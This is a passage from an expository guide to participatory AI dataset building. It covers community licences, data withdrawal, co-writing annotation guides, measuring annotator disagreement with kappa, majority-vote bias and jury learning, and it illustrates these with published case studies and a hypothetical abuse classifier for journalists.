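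A collective refusal also affects members who disagree with it. Someone who relies on voice software at work may accept a risk that the rest of the group rejects. Individuals can usually decide about their own recordings, but in a small community one person's recordings may help identify others. Sheppard and colleagues therefore ask groups to agree in advance on which choices need consensus.

### What a licence can enforce

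Data sovereignty is the principle that a people or community should govern data about itself, including who uses the data and for what. Indigenous peoples have done much to develop the idea. A community licence is meant to put some of that control into legal terms that stay attached to the dataset when it is shared.

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped the three disability organisations write licences for their photographs. The organisations had reason to be careful, since people have used image generators to create fake influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. After a 90-minute lesson on copyright and open data, each project lead spent an hour filling in a worksheet. They began with a standard licence from the non-profit Creative Commons, either CC0, which lets anyone do anything with the data, or CC BY-SA, which requires users to give credit and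 to share adapted versions on the same terms.

The leads could add clauses to this base on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses and community values. The worksheet included suggested bans on pornography, defamation and surveillance, including facial recognition, and the leads could also write their own. Choksi and colleagues found that the exercise made decisions about data more accessible to the organisations and tied those decisions more closely to the organisations' values, although concerns about monitoring and enforcement remained.

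The exercise did not cover the biggest decision, whether to release the datasets at all, because the project's contracts had already asked the organisations to release them openly. The leads chose only the conditions of release. Some combinations on the worksheet are also doubtful. For example, CC0 gives up control over the work, which contradicts any ban added to it. An organisation would need a lawyer to check the final text.

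A licence gives a copyright owner grounds to demand that someone stop breaking its terms, and to sue if they don't. It is most useful against a known company that copies a whole dataset and has money or a reputation to lose. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph, so an organisation needs their permission as well as the consent of the person shown. Copyright does not normally cover facts, such as which festival a dish belongs to. Some countries also allow at least some AI training on copyrighted work without the owner's permission.

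Violations may be harder to find than to prove. Image generators do not come with a list of the pictures they were trained on, and a small charity has little chance of discovering that a company abroad used its library. Controlling access to the data helps more than the wording of the terms of use. Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI datasets, lets owners require people to request access before downloading. Owners then know who downloaded the data, but cannot stop them from passing it on.

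A community could instead place its data in a trust, whose trustee must act in the community's interests, or in a cooperative, whose members decide together. These arrangements have legal limits too. Choksi and colleagues note that people in the European Union cannot currently transfer to a trustee their right to have personal data erased, so each person has to exercise it individually.

### How someone withdraws

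Before a dataset is made public, the organisers can delete a contribution if they can find it. World Wide Dishes accepted anonymous submissions and stored personal details separately from the dishes. This protects contributors, but organisers may not be able to tell which entry belongs to someone who wants to withdraw. Giving each contributor a private code would help. The organisers must also decide how much to delete. In the disability study, one photograph could lead to a written explanation, marked objects, a prompt, generated images and ratings. A consent form should list which of these will be deleted with the photograph.

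After a dataset is published, the organisers can remove an item from the official version and ask known users to do the same, but they cannot recall other copies. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so people who already have a photograph may keep using it on the original terms even if its owner stops offering it.

Removing the item from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Each training example slightly alters many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples alter the same numbers again. No single part of the classifier contains the journalist's message, so the platform cannot delete it directly. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the message, which can be extremely expensive for a large language model. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, try to cancel the influence of particular examples, but it is difficult to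 prove that none of that influence remains.

A small classifier costs much less to retrain than a large model, so the network could ask the platform to leave withdrawn messages out of the next version and retire the old one by an agreed date. If the platform also wants to use the messages in a large model, it should ask for separate consent and tell the journalists when training will start. After that date, a withdrawal might only keep their messages out of future models.

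## Writing the categories and instructions together

Once the platform has messages to learn from, someone has to write down what counts as abuse. The difficult cases only appear when people label real messages, so most projects write the annotation guide in rounds. They draft categories, have several people label the same small batch, discuss the disagreements, revise the guide and label more.

### The working cycle

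Conventional projects work this way too. *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) advises teams to test a draft on a sample themselves, watch annotators try it, ask for comments and repeat until satisfied. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical-trial abstracts, the team revised its guide after each of three batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts. The team then froze the text as "version 1", checked the annotators' understanding on eight more abstracts and labelled the remaining 360, making any later changes as amendments.

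The cycle becomes participatory when affected people can change the categories as well as point out unclear wording. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) describes how people who stutter and speech-language pathologists helped write a guide to labelling stuttered speech. There was good reason to involve people who stutter. When two researchers who stutter checked 2,621 clips from a widely used English dataset, they adjusted more than a quarter of the labels, mostly because annotators had mistaken ordinary hesitation for stuttering.

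In the early sessions, participants discussed the draft guide, labelled a five-minute recording and compared their answers. The team then revised the guide before the next session. One speaker seemed to repeat the word "how" and stretch its first sound. A participant who stutters instead heard a block, in which the speaker is stuck and keeps trying to get the word out. He compared it to bumping against a jammed door rather than slowly pushing a heavy one open. The team added a warning to the guide that what annotators hear may differ from the underlying stutter.

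A draft gives people something to criticise, but it can limit what they think of changing. Tang and colleagues took their five types of stuttering from an existing dataset, and the participants in the design sessions saw no need to add or remove any. Later, a man reviewing the labels on his own speech suggested adding a label for silence, since a speaker can be stuck without making a sound. Organisers should therefore ask early what the draft leaves out, and ask again after people have done some labelling.

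For each round, the team should record:

- the version of the guide, the items people labelled and who took part;
- each person's label before the discussion, with their reasons where they disagreed;
- every proposed change, who proposed it and why the group accepted or rejected it;
- the old and new wording;
- which earlier items someone needs to label again.

Tang and colleagues published a short log of changes, which gives the session that led to each change and the resulting wording. For example, "elongated sound" became "elongated syllable" after a session with people who stutter.

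When a labelling rule changes, it is easy to forget to relabel earlier items. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil-society organisations to build a dataset of online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. After each of the first two batches, the researchers met the annotators to discuss disagreements. One problem was that the definition of "gendered" content did not make clear how to label posts that insulted a man with a slur for women. They agreed to label such posts as gendered but not as gender-based violence, unless the slur was so extreme that it would probably distress women who read it. The annotators then relabelled earlier posts under the new rule. Otherwise, the model would have learned from two incompatible definitions. However, the researchers had defined the labels themselves, so the annotators could influence the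 scheme but did not have the right to decide it.

### The feminicide news workshops

Gao and colleagues gave participants more freedom to change the scheme. They studied news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Reporters often blame the victim or treat each killing as an isolated event, so the researchers wanted a dataset of harmful and constructive reporting that might later support a tool for newsrooms. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, most of them activists, journalists or researchers.

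The six researchers drafted the first categories from published reporting guidelines and from one member's decade of monitoring feminicide in Uruguay. They wrote the draft in English, translated it into Spanish and Portuguese, and presented it as a starting point. Fifty people joined an online workshop in the three languages in December 2024. In groups of five to ten, they each read and labelled one to three articles, then discussed their labels.

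The draft covered only the text of an article, but participants pointed out that photographs can also suggest that the victim was at fault or the killer had an excuse, so the researchers added images to the task. Participants also proposed a category for passive phrasing that excuses the perpetrator, such as "A woman was killed," which leaves out the man who killed her. This construction is common in Spanish-language coverage.

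Other problems came from trying to write one scheme for everyone. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish it became "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse or justify feminicide. An annotator who followed the translated example would have labelled an excuse for murder as sensational language. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime, because countries document crimes differently. A participant in a later workshop explained that the location lets activists map the killings, but naming a poor neighbourhood invites readers to call everyone there violent.

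The researchers held separate workshops instead of settling these differences by vote or by their own ruling. They ran one in Spanish for 31 people in May 2025 and one in English for 14 in July. This time participants could send in articles from their own regions beforehand, and some of them led the discussions. The groups were smaller, with three to five people from the same country or region.

Participants in the Mexican group read an article about the killing of a sex worker. The article repeatedly mentioned her work as an escort, while its description of the man accused of killing her changed from "client" to "banker", a word that suggests power in Mexico. "His prestige grows as hers declines," one participant said. The group wanted labels for what an article says about the perpetrator, including his occupation and his relationship to the victim. Participants in both the Spanish and English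 workshops discussed adding a category for articles that focus on the perpetrator and neglect the victim.

A Caribbean group discussed a Cuban report of a 17-year-old killed with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase as sensational. Another argued that mentioning the weapon also portrays the community as violent, whereas reporters treat guns and wealthy killers differently. The first participant changed her mind and proposed that the definition of "othering" (presenting people as alien or inferior) should cover such details. The researchers refined the category accordingly.

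A European group had trouble with an article that described a murder in many paragraphs of forensic detail. The category "sensational language" covered the article's tone but not the amount of detail, so the group worked out a separate category for excessive detail. It did not want to discourage all detail, though. One participant, a researcher, said that facts such as the killer following and threatening the victim had helped her recognise a pattern of control.

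After the workshops, 28 people continued labelling individually for pay, 18 working in Spanish and 10 in English. They each labelled between one and 60 articles, an average of 15.5. They could keep questioning the categories in a group chat, a weekly online meeting and a shared notes board. When they noticed that the dataset had few examples of good reporting, they looked for more.

These changes are good evidence that participants found things the experts had missed, but weaker evidence that the resulting labels are better, because Gao and colleagues did not compare them with labels made from an expert-written guide or report a model trained on them. The researchers also ran the project they were evaluating, although they are frank about what went wrong.

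### Limiting the context and agreeing for a purpose

One of the two lessons Gao and colleagues draw from the project is the value of "bounding" context, which means limiting the range of situations that a single scheme has to cover. The Spanish workshop could reach a working agreement because most participants came from Latin America and shared enough history to explain their differences to each other. The English workshop had people from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, most of whom spoke English as a second language. Their discussions of terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death" were interesting but much harder to turn into common rules. A participant from Egypt added that English-language coverage in the region is usually more progressive than Arabic coverage, so a scheme based on it would miss how most people there read about these killings.

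Organisers therefore need to ask what knowledge the labels depend on, because a shared language is not always the right limit. Labelling news about feminicide depended mainly on knowledge of a place. Labelling for the abuse classifier may depend on knowledge of both place and profession, since a reporter in one country may recognise a local threat that a reporter elsewhere would miss.

A narrower scheme is harder to compare with others. If the Spanish and English guides define "othering" differently, a higher count in one language may reflect only the difference in definitions. Narrowing also leaves people out. Portuguese speakers made up 8% of the first workshop, but the researchers had not held a follow-up for them and were still working out whether they could. Even a national group contains minorities whose experience differs from that of the rest of the group.

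The other lesson is what the researchers call "tactical consensus", which they describe as "a practical agreement, collectively negotiated". It gives developers the consistent labels they need in a particular context. Participants don't have to agree on the one true meaning of an article, only on "the most politically useful annotation strategy to achieve a specific goal" that they have stated.

The dispute over crime locations shows why the purpose matters. Labelling an exact address as harmful makes sense if the goal is to stop newsrooms from stigmatising poor neighbourhoods, but the same address is valuable if the goal is to help activists map killings. A developer who uses labels made for one of these purposes to serve the other will train a model to do the wrong thing. The guide should state the goal at the top, and the community should have a say in any new use of the labels.

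A group that relies on tactical consensus gives up the claim that its labels are simply correct, and the consensus can hide the views of people who went along with it to make progress. Tactical consensus also depends on who chose the goal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A platform that brings together journalists, moderators and free-speech campaigners cannot count on this. If these groups want different things from the classifier, calling the outcome a tactical consensus would hide the fact that one side won.

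### When the labels themselves are at fault

Participants may also find that the scheme requires a distinction they can't make or don't need. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) studied six people labelling social media sentences for hostility or prejudice towards autistic people. An autistic researcher led the study, and four of the annotators were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, ADHD, dyslexia and other differences.

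The first scheme had three labels: explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist and not ableist. "Ableist" here means discriminating against disabled people. After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and Rizvi changed the labels. She added an "unrelated" label at their request. Rizvi then separated prejudice against autistic people from prejudice against disabled people in general, but annotators could not reliably tell the two apart, because some slurs target both groups. They also disagreed about what made a sentence "explicit". Some looked for slurs, while others considered how much harm the sentence might do. Rizvi had expected this distinction to matter to them, but they preferred to drop it. In a final design session, they reduced the scheme to two labels, anti-autistic and not anti-autistic.

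The discussions also exposed faults in the guidance. One sentence mentioned a bill by its number, and annotators who didn't know the bill couldn't tell whether the sentence was related to disability. Other sentences might have been sarcastic. Rizvi added a glossary that annotators could extend. The annotators also asked to be able to change old labels, because the discussions had changed their minds. For example, they first labelled a clinical sentence about "atypical" responses in autistic children as implicitly ableist, but called it explicitly ableist after discussing the idea that there is one normal kind of brain.

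Agreement rose over the rounds, but the simpler labels may not be the only reason, because the annotators had also had more practice and saw different sentences each time. Rizvi warns that with only two labels, a sentence that needs more context ends up as "not anti-autistic", even if it is a veiled insult. A sentence in which an autistic person uses a slur with pride may be labelled "anti-autistic", and a moderation system trained on it could censor them. Autistic people may also want to keep the distinction between implicit and explicit prejudice, even though annotators found it inconvenient. Rizvi leaves that question to future research. A project should consult the people it is meant to protect before letting labellers remove a category for convenience.

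*AUTALIC* (2024), a larger dataset also described in Rizvi's dissertation, dealt with some of these faults in the labelling software. Annotators saw the sentences before and after the one they were judging. They could answer "yes", "no" or "needs more context", and they could go back and change their labels. They still often contradicted their own earlier answers.

Tattle and its partners had faced the problem of missing context some years earlier, when they built the Uli dataset of online gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) report in *The Uli Dataset* that the team first interviewed more than thirty activists and researchers in 2021. Four team members then spent three months labelling small batches and reducing a long list of abuse types to two questions. Activists and researchers who had experienced abuse joined them and did the main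 labelling between March and July 2022.

The new annotators learned the guide in pairs. Each pair labelled a hundred posts, discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise two or three times. Some annotators had misread the guide, but others were imagining different situations, because the posts did not show whom the author was addressing. The team therefore split the question "Is the post gendered abuse?" into two, one for when the post is not directed at a person of marginalised gender and one for when it is. For 6,058 of the roughly 23,000 posts, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently, which the original question could not have recorded.

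Arora and colleagues also handled translation better than the later feminicide project did at first. They translated the definitions, but Hindi and Tamil speakers on the team chose new examples that served the same purpose as the English ones. This makes a mistake like "crimen pasional" less likely, as long as the English guide explains what each example is meant to teach.

### When to stop revising

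Conventional advice is to finalize the guide once a statistical measure shows that annotators agree well enough. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) gives this advice and says that two rounds are usually enough. This is a sensible check on clarity, but a guide that equated abuse with insults would pass in the first round even though it left out other kinds of abuse.

A participatory project should also test the guide on cases that participants have picked to expose its flaws, and on items from people who were missing from earlier rounds. It can stop revising the guide when a fresh batch leads to no change the participants think important and the remaining disagreements don't come from the wording. Some disagreement will remain after any number of rounds. One participant who worked with Tang and colleagues, and who had trained annotators before, estimated that annotators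 could be consistent in about 80% of cases. Even two people who stutter listened to the same clip repeatedly and could not agree on whether it contained a slight block, a disagreement that another definition would not have resolved.

When drafting stops, the team fixes a version of the guide for the main batch of labels, but the community may still want to change it later. Tang and colleagues appointed two stewards, a speech-language pathologist and a man who had contributed recordings of his own stuttering, to keep reviewing and refining the labels. Developers may reasonably object that they can't train a model on rules that keep changing, and dated versions with scheduled amendments meet most of that objection. The mandate should also specify who can declare the guide finished. If the developer alone decides, it can end the discussion just before the community reaches the category the developer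 likes least. If the money runs out before the guide is finished, the team should publish the questions it left open.

### A revised entry

The abuse classifier's guide might start with a definition of threats that is clear and easy to apply but misses the message about the school. The table shows how the journalists' network could revise it after two rounds of labelling. The details are invented.

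| Part of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | To find messages that a person should review for the recipient's safety. Do not use these labels to delete messages automatically. |
| Definition | The sender says they will harm the recipient. | The sender says or implies that someone may harm the recipient or a person close to her. The message need not contain hostile words. |
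| Context | None | Read the sender's earlier messages. If the answer depends on something you can't see, choose "needs more context". Do not guess. |
| Counts as a threat | "I will kill you." | Also: "Your daughter's school looks lovely," from a stranger who has attacked her articles. |
| Does not count | None | The same sentence from a friend who has just visited the school; a journalist quoting a threat to report it. |
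| Still in dispute | None | A hostile stranger names only the recipient's city. Five people said "not a threat" and three said "threat". Use "not a threat" for now and add the tag "location". |
| Revision note | None | Version 2, after round 2. Six of eight people had labelled the school message "not abusive" because the old definition required a stated intention. Relabel all earlier messages that mention family, home or work. |

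Before adopting the new entry, the network should give it to a few journalists who missed the discussion and ask them to label a dozen new messages. If they need someone to explain what the group meant, the network should add that explanation to the guide.

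## Labelling together and handling disagreement

The journalists' revised guide did not settle how to label a message in which a hostile stranger named only the recipient's city. Five people labelled it "not a threat" and three labelled it "threat". The three may have misread the message, or they may know something about stalking that the other five don't. A project manager who adopts the majority label cannot tell from the vote count which explanation is right.

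### Why annotators disagree

Harvey and colleagues advise teams to find the source of a disagreement before they act on it. Managers often skip this step. In one study they cite, managers treated low agreement as the annotators' error, rejected the work of large numbers of people and refused to pay them. This is unfair, and if the instructions were unclear, the next group of annotators will disagree too. The table adapts Harvey and colleagues' categories to the abuse classifier.

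| Cause | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A tired annotator sees no insult in the message about the school and marks it harmless, although the guide lists it as a threat. | Show her the message again two weeks later, without her first answer. A slip will usually disappear. | Correct the label; give feedback or shorten the sessions. |
| Unclear instructions | The guide does not say whether naming a city counts. | Ask each annotator which rule they applied. If the guide's own writers cannot settle the case from the text, the text is at fault. | Add a rule and an example, then relabel similar messages. |
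| Missing context | Nobody can see whether the sender is a friend. | Offer "needs more context" as an answer, then show the earlier messages and see whether people now agree. | Supply the context, or leave the message out. |
| Real difference of judgement | Everyone knows the sender is hostile. Some take the city's name as a warning, others as bluster. | Each person gives the same answer twice, reads the rule in the same way and has the same information. | Keep the different labels and apply a decision rule agreed in advance. |

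The repeat test is easy to run, but hardly anyone uses it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported testing whether annotators agreed with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement between two people therefore comes from inconsistency within each of them. The test can miss misunderstandings of the guide, because an annotator may make the same mistake twice, so the team should also ask for reasons.

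The causes of disagreement also overlap. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which the people it targets use among themselves as a sign of pride or solidarity. Whether a post containing it is hateful depends on who wrote it. Annotators who don't know who wrote the post may imagine different authors, much as the Uli annotators imagined different situations. They may then appear to hold different values.

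### What kappa measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This can make them look better than they are when one label is rare. If nearly every message is harmless, two people who never read the messages and always answer "harmless" will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

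Suppose a journalist and a moderator label the same 200 messages, and each marks 20% of them as harmful.

| | Moderator: harmful | Moderator: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Journalist: harmful** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Journalist: not harmful** | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of the 200 messages, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often their labels would match if each still marked 20% of the messages as harmful but chose them at random. Both would say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the messages and "not harmful" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68 in total. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53, which means they achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The table shows that they agreed on only 25 of the 55 messages that at least one of them marked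 as harmful.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance and a negative value means less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. Scores on subjective tasks are often low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.27 on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions, and 0.46 on HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech.

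There is no accepted threshold for a good score, and scores from different datasets are hard to compare because kappa depends on how common each label is. If the journalist and the moderator had each marked half the messages as harmful, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

A rising kappa can be a bad sign. Suppose the 15 messages that only the journalist marked are veiled threats, and her manager, who wants better agreement, tells her to stop marking them. She now marks 25 messages, all of which the moderator marked too. Observed agreement rises to 0.925 and kappa to 0.73, but the 15 veiled threats are no longer labelled as threats in the dataset.

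Annotators may keep their disagreement to themselves without being told to. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe workers who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. They started from 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and analysed the 346 in which annotation was a substantial part of the work. They conclude that researchers routinely treat disagreement as noise, and that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels. The second claim goes too far, since agreement also rises when a team clears up a confusing instruction. The review groups papers by theme and does not measure how often high scores come from suppressed dissent. A team whose kappa rose can check its records of each round to see whose labels changed, and whether the change followed a new rule or a reprimand.

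Munir and colleagues also found a shift towards having people check labels that a model has suggested. Workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Two people who both accept the model's suggestion will agree, even if neither has thought about the message. Annotators should therefore enter their own label before they see any suggestion.

### How a majority vote erases a minority

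Most projects settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 20% of the annotators are women journalists and the platform draws five annotators at random for each message. The journalists can outvote the others only if at least three of the five are journalists, which happens for about 5.8% of messages. For about 33% of messages, none of the five is a journalist.

Hiring more annotators per message makes this worse, because larger samples resemble the pool more closely. With eleven, the journalists would have a majority on only about 1.2% of messages. These figures show how often the journalists would win the vote if no other annotator agreed with them. They don't measure the share of wrong labels, because other annotators will often agree with the journalists.

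In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a standard classifier on annotators' combined toxicity ratings of online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared its predictions with individual annotators' ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for White annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. Developers who pool preference pairs to train a reward model can lose a minority's judgements in the same way.

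### Talking until people agree

Discussion works well for the first three causes of disagreement, as when one person points out a rule the other missed or explains a local phrase. Munir and colleagues cite research on conflict zones, where annotators disagreed on as much as 71% of hate speech and discussion among local experts revealed context that labels alone leave out.

Discussion is less suitable for real differences of judgement. A senior reporter may talk a freelancer out of a correct label, and people who are tired of arguing may settle for a tactical consensus that suits one purpose and conceals the dissent. Discussion is also slow, so a project with thousands of messages can discuss only a sample. The labels recorded before the discussion should stay in the dataset whatever the group decides.

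### Recruiting only the affected group

If all the annotators are women journalists, people outside the group cannot outvote them. They may also know things that outside annotators do not. But members of the same group may still disagree with each other, as a study of reclaimed slurs found.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each labelled 100 social media posts containing a slur against a community they belonged to, judging whether the slur was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

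Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, did not exceed 0.33 on any question. When annotators were asked whether to report a post by a fellow member, it was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. For an outsider's post containing the n-word, it was −0.06. Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed some reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur against gay people, because they saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed.

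Chance and colleagues reasonably conclude that labels from community members are not enough to produce a reliable standard, but the low scores do not show how much members differ in their values. The annotators had no training, saw posts without the surrounding conversation and were encouraged to choose an answer even when unsure. One reader took a post saying that women "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, a disagreement caused by missing context. The study also did not include outsiders, so it cannot show whether members agree with each other more than outsiders do.

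The members' labels were still useful. Chance and colleagues compared them with scores from Perspective API, an automated tool for detecting abusive language. For posts containing the n-word, the tool's scores were closer to the annotators' judgements when the annotators supposed an outsider had written the post. The score then differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.42 when they supposed a Black author.

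Disabled people also differ over what is offensive. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) showed disabled participants a story in which a blind woman feels accomplished as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of them called the line ableist because it praised her for an ordinary task. A majority vote would have labelled the line harmless despite their objections.

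### Storing every label and weighting groups

A team can keep each person's label instead of only the final one. This costs almost nothing, because the team has already paid for the labels, and it lets others combine the labels by a different rule later. Developers can also train a model on the separate labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) did this by treating each annotator's labels as a separate task. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which such models outperformed models trained on majority-vote labels.

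Even with stored labels, the platform still has to decide whether to flag a message, and a prediction that 40% of people would call it a threat does not show who those people are. In a small network, a full record of someone's labels, together with her age and employer, could also reveal who she is. To protect privacy, the team should replace names with codes and publish only the personal details that a later user needs.

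Weighting gives some people's labels more influence. For example, the platform could give journalists half the total weight on every message. If one journalist and four others label a message, her vote counts for 0.5 and each of theirs for 0.125, so she prevails if just one of them agrees with her. Because the weights are written down, people can argue about them. But one woman then speaks for all journalists, and her mistakes carry extra weight along with her insight. Weighting also fails on the third of messages that no journalist sees. Assigning at least three journalists to each message that might be a threat would solve both problems better than a heavier weight.

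### Jury learning

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed that developers choose whose judgement a classifier should follow by specifying a jury of annotators. The developer allocates twelve seats by characteristics that the dataset records, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The system picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment without showing it to them, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

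To predict a juror's rating, the model learns from that person's past labels and from people who labelled similarly, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. On comments the annotators had not rated in training, the standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on average. A version that used only each annotator's groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also used information about the individual, was off by 0.61, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership.

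Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed the answers of 16. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The study shows that the choice of jurors affects how comments are classified, but not that the new classifications were better.

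Jury learning is attractive mainly because it lets people inspect a choice that is otherwise hidden. A developer can also vary the jury with the subject, or have the system find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. The main danger is false confidence, because when a group has few annotators, the model relies on data from people who resemble them and may erase what is distinctive about the group. The test data had only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example. Whoever chooses the jurors also has the power, so if the platform chooses alone, the journalists have no more say than before, yet the platform can claim that they sat on the jury.

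### Does identity predict labels?

Weighting and juries both assume that a person's group helps predict how they will label. Some studies support this. Pei and Jurgens (2023), cited in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), found that labels differed systematically by age, gender, race and education in tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), such effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ people label homophobic posts.

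*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyses Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and three other datasets of harmful language. Its statistical model accounts for some people rating everything more harshly than others, because a few harsh raters who happen to be old can otherwise make age look important. In this model, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect by itself on Pei and Jurgens's ratings, or on those in a second dataset.

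The combination of person and text mattered more. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones did, and another dataset showed signs that women rated posts with slurs about prostitution as more toxic. Even these patterns were unstable. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that demographics explain little of the variation in how people label the same item. In three datasets, no single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of that variation. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. Maurer and colleagues used two of the same datasets,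 so the studies do not confirm each other independently.

Wang and colleagues also gave language models each annotator's demographic profile. The profiles hardly improved the models' predictions of individual labels, but they helped the models estimate how a whole population would judge an item, cutting the mean squared error from 0.191 to about 0.13. Individual differences affect a single label much more than group membership does, but they largely cancel out in an average.

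A small average effect across a dataset can also hide a large effect on the messages that matter most. Suppose journalists are involved because they can help identify veiled threats, and they label 980 of 1,000 messages the same way as other annotators but split along group lines on the other 20, all of them veiled threats. Being a journalist would then explain very little about the labels overall but nearly everything about the labels on those 20.

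The evidence counts against guessing people's labels from their identity. Knowing that someone is a woman journalist is a poor basis for predicting her label, so a project needs labels from several women journalists. Maurer and colleagues similarly advise that many women of different backgrounds should label slurs aimed at women, but that less controversial items may need fewer people.

### Asking annotators about their own position

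Most projects record annotators' identity once, on a form. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) instead asked annotators which parts of their background mattered to each judgement. Thirty crowd workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with a part of their identity and explained the connection. Five of them later gave interviews.

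Workers drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman referred to her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty product. Another worker had called the job advertisement "very fair" but reconsidered when she noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. A form filled in at the start would not have recorded which identity a worker drew on for each text, or that a worker had changed her mind.

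The explanations were not always reliable. One worker objected that the beauty product excluded people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender". The questions also invited workers to explain their ratings in terms of their identity, and no comparison group rated the texts without those questions, so the study cannot show how much identity influenced the ratings.

Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit privilege. Others wrote only a word or two, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a way of withdrawing. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so it cost about £4.80 per person for two texts. The time included introductory exercises that workers would not need to repeat, but the method is still too slow for a whole dataset.

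The journalists' network could use a shorter version for messages that still divide its members, asking only "What in your experience led you to this answer?" The question should be optional, because answering it may mean disclosing something like having been followed home. Suppose two of the three members who called the city message a threat explain that their own stalkers began by naming the city. The vote would still be five to three, but the network would have a reason to send such messages to a human reviewer whenever at least a third of its members see a threat.

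## Deciding what counts as an acceptable output

Even if the network's members agree that the message about the school is a threat, they still have to decide what a chatbot should tell the journalist who received it. An accurate answer could still terrify her or make her feel foolish for asking. The network therefore needs rules for answers as well as labels for messages. The table compares four ways to get such rules from members. The products shown in it are invented.

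| Method | Procedure | Sample product | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing sample outputs | Members rate and discuss several answers to the journalist. | "Do not tell her she is overreacting." | The rules cover only the kinds of answer that members saw. |
| Voting on principles | Members propose short statements and vote on them. | "The AI should take threats seriously." | Vague statements win, and disputed ones drop out. |
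| Interviewing people about values | An interviewer asks what members pay attention to when a friend is in danger. | "Look for steps that leave the decision with her." | The interviewer's wording can shape the answer. |
| Writing behavioural rules | People with relevant knowledge specify what the chatbot must do in a given case. | "If a hostile stranger mentions her child's school, advise her to keep the message." | The rule may rest on a wrong prediction, and it misses cases nobody foresaw. |

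### Discussing sample outputs

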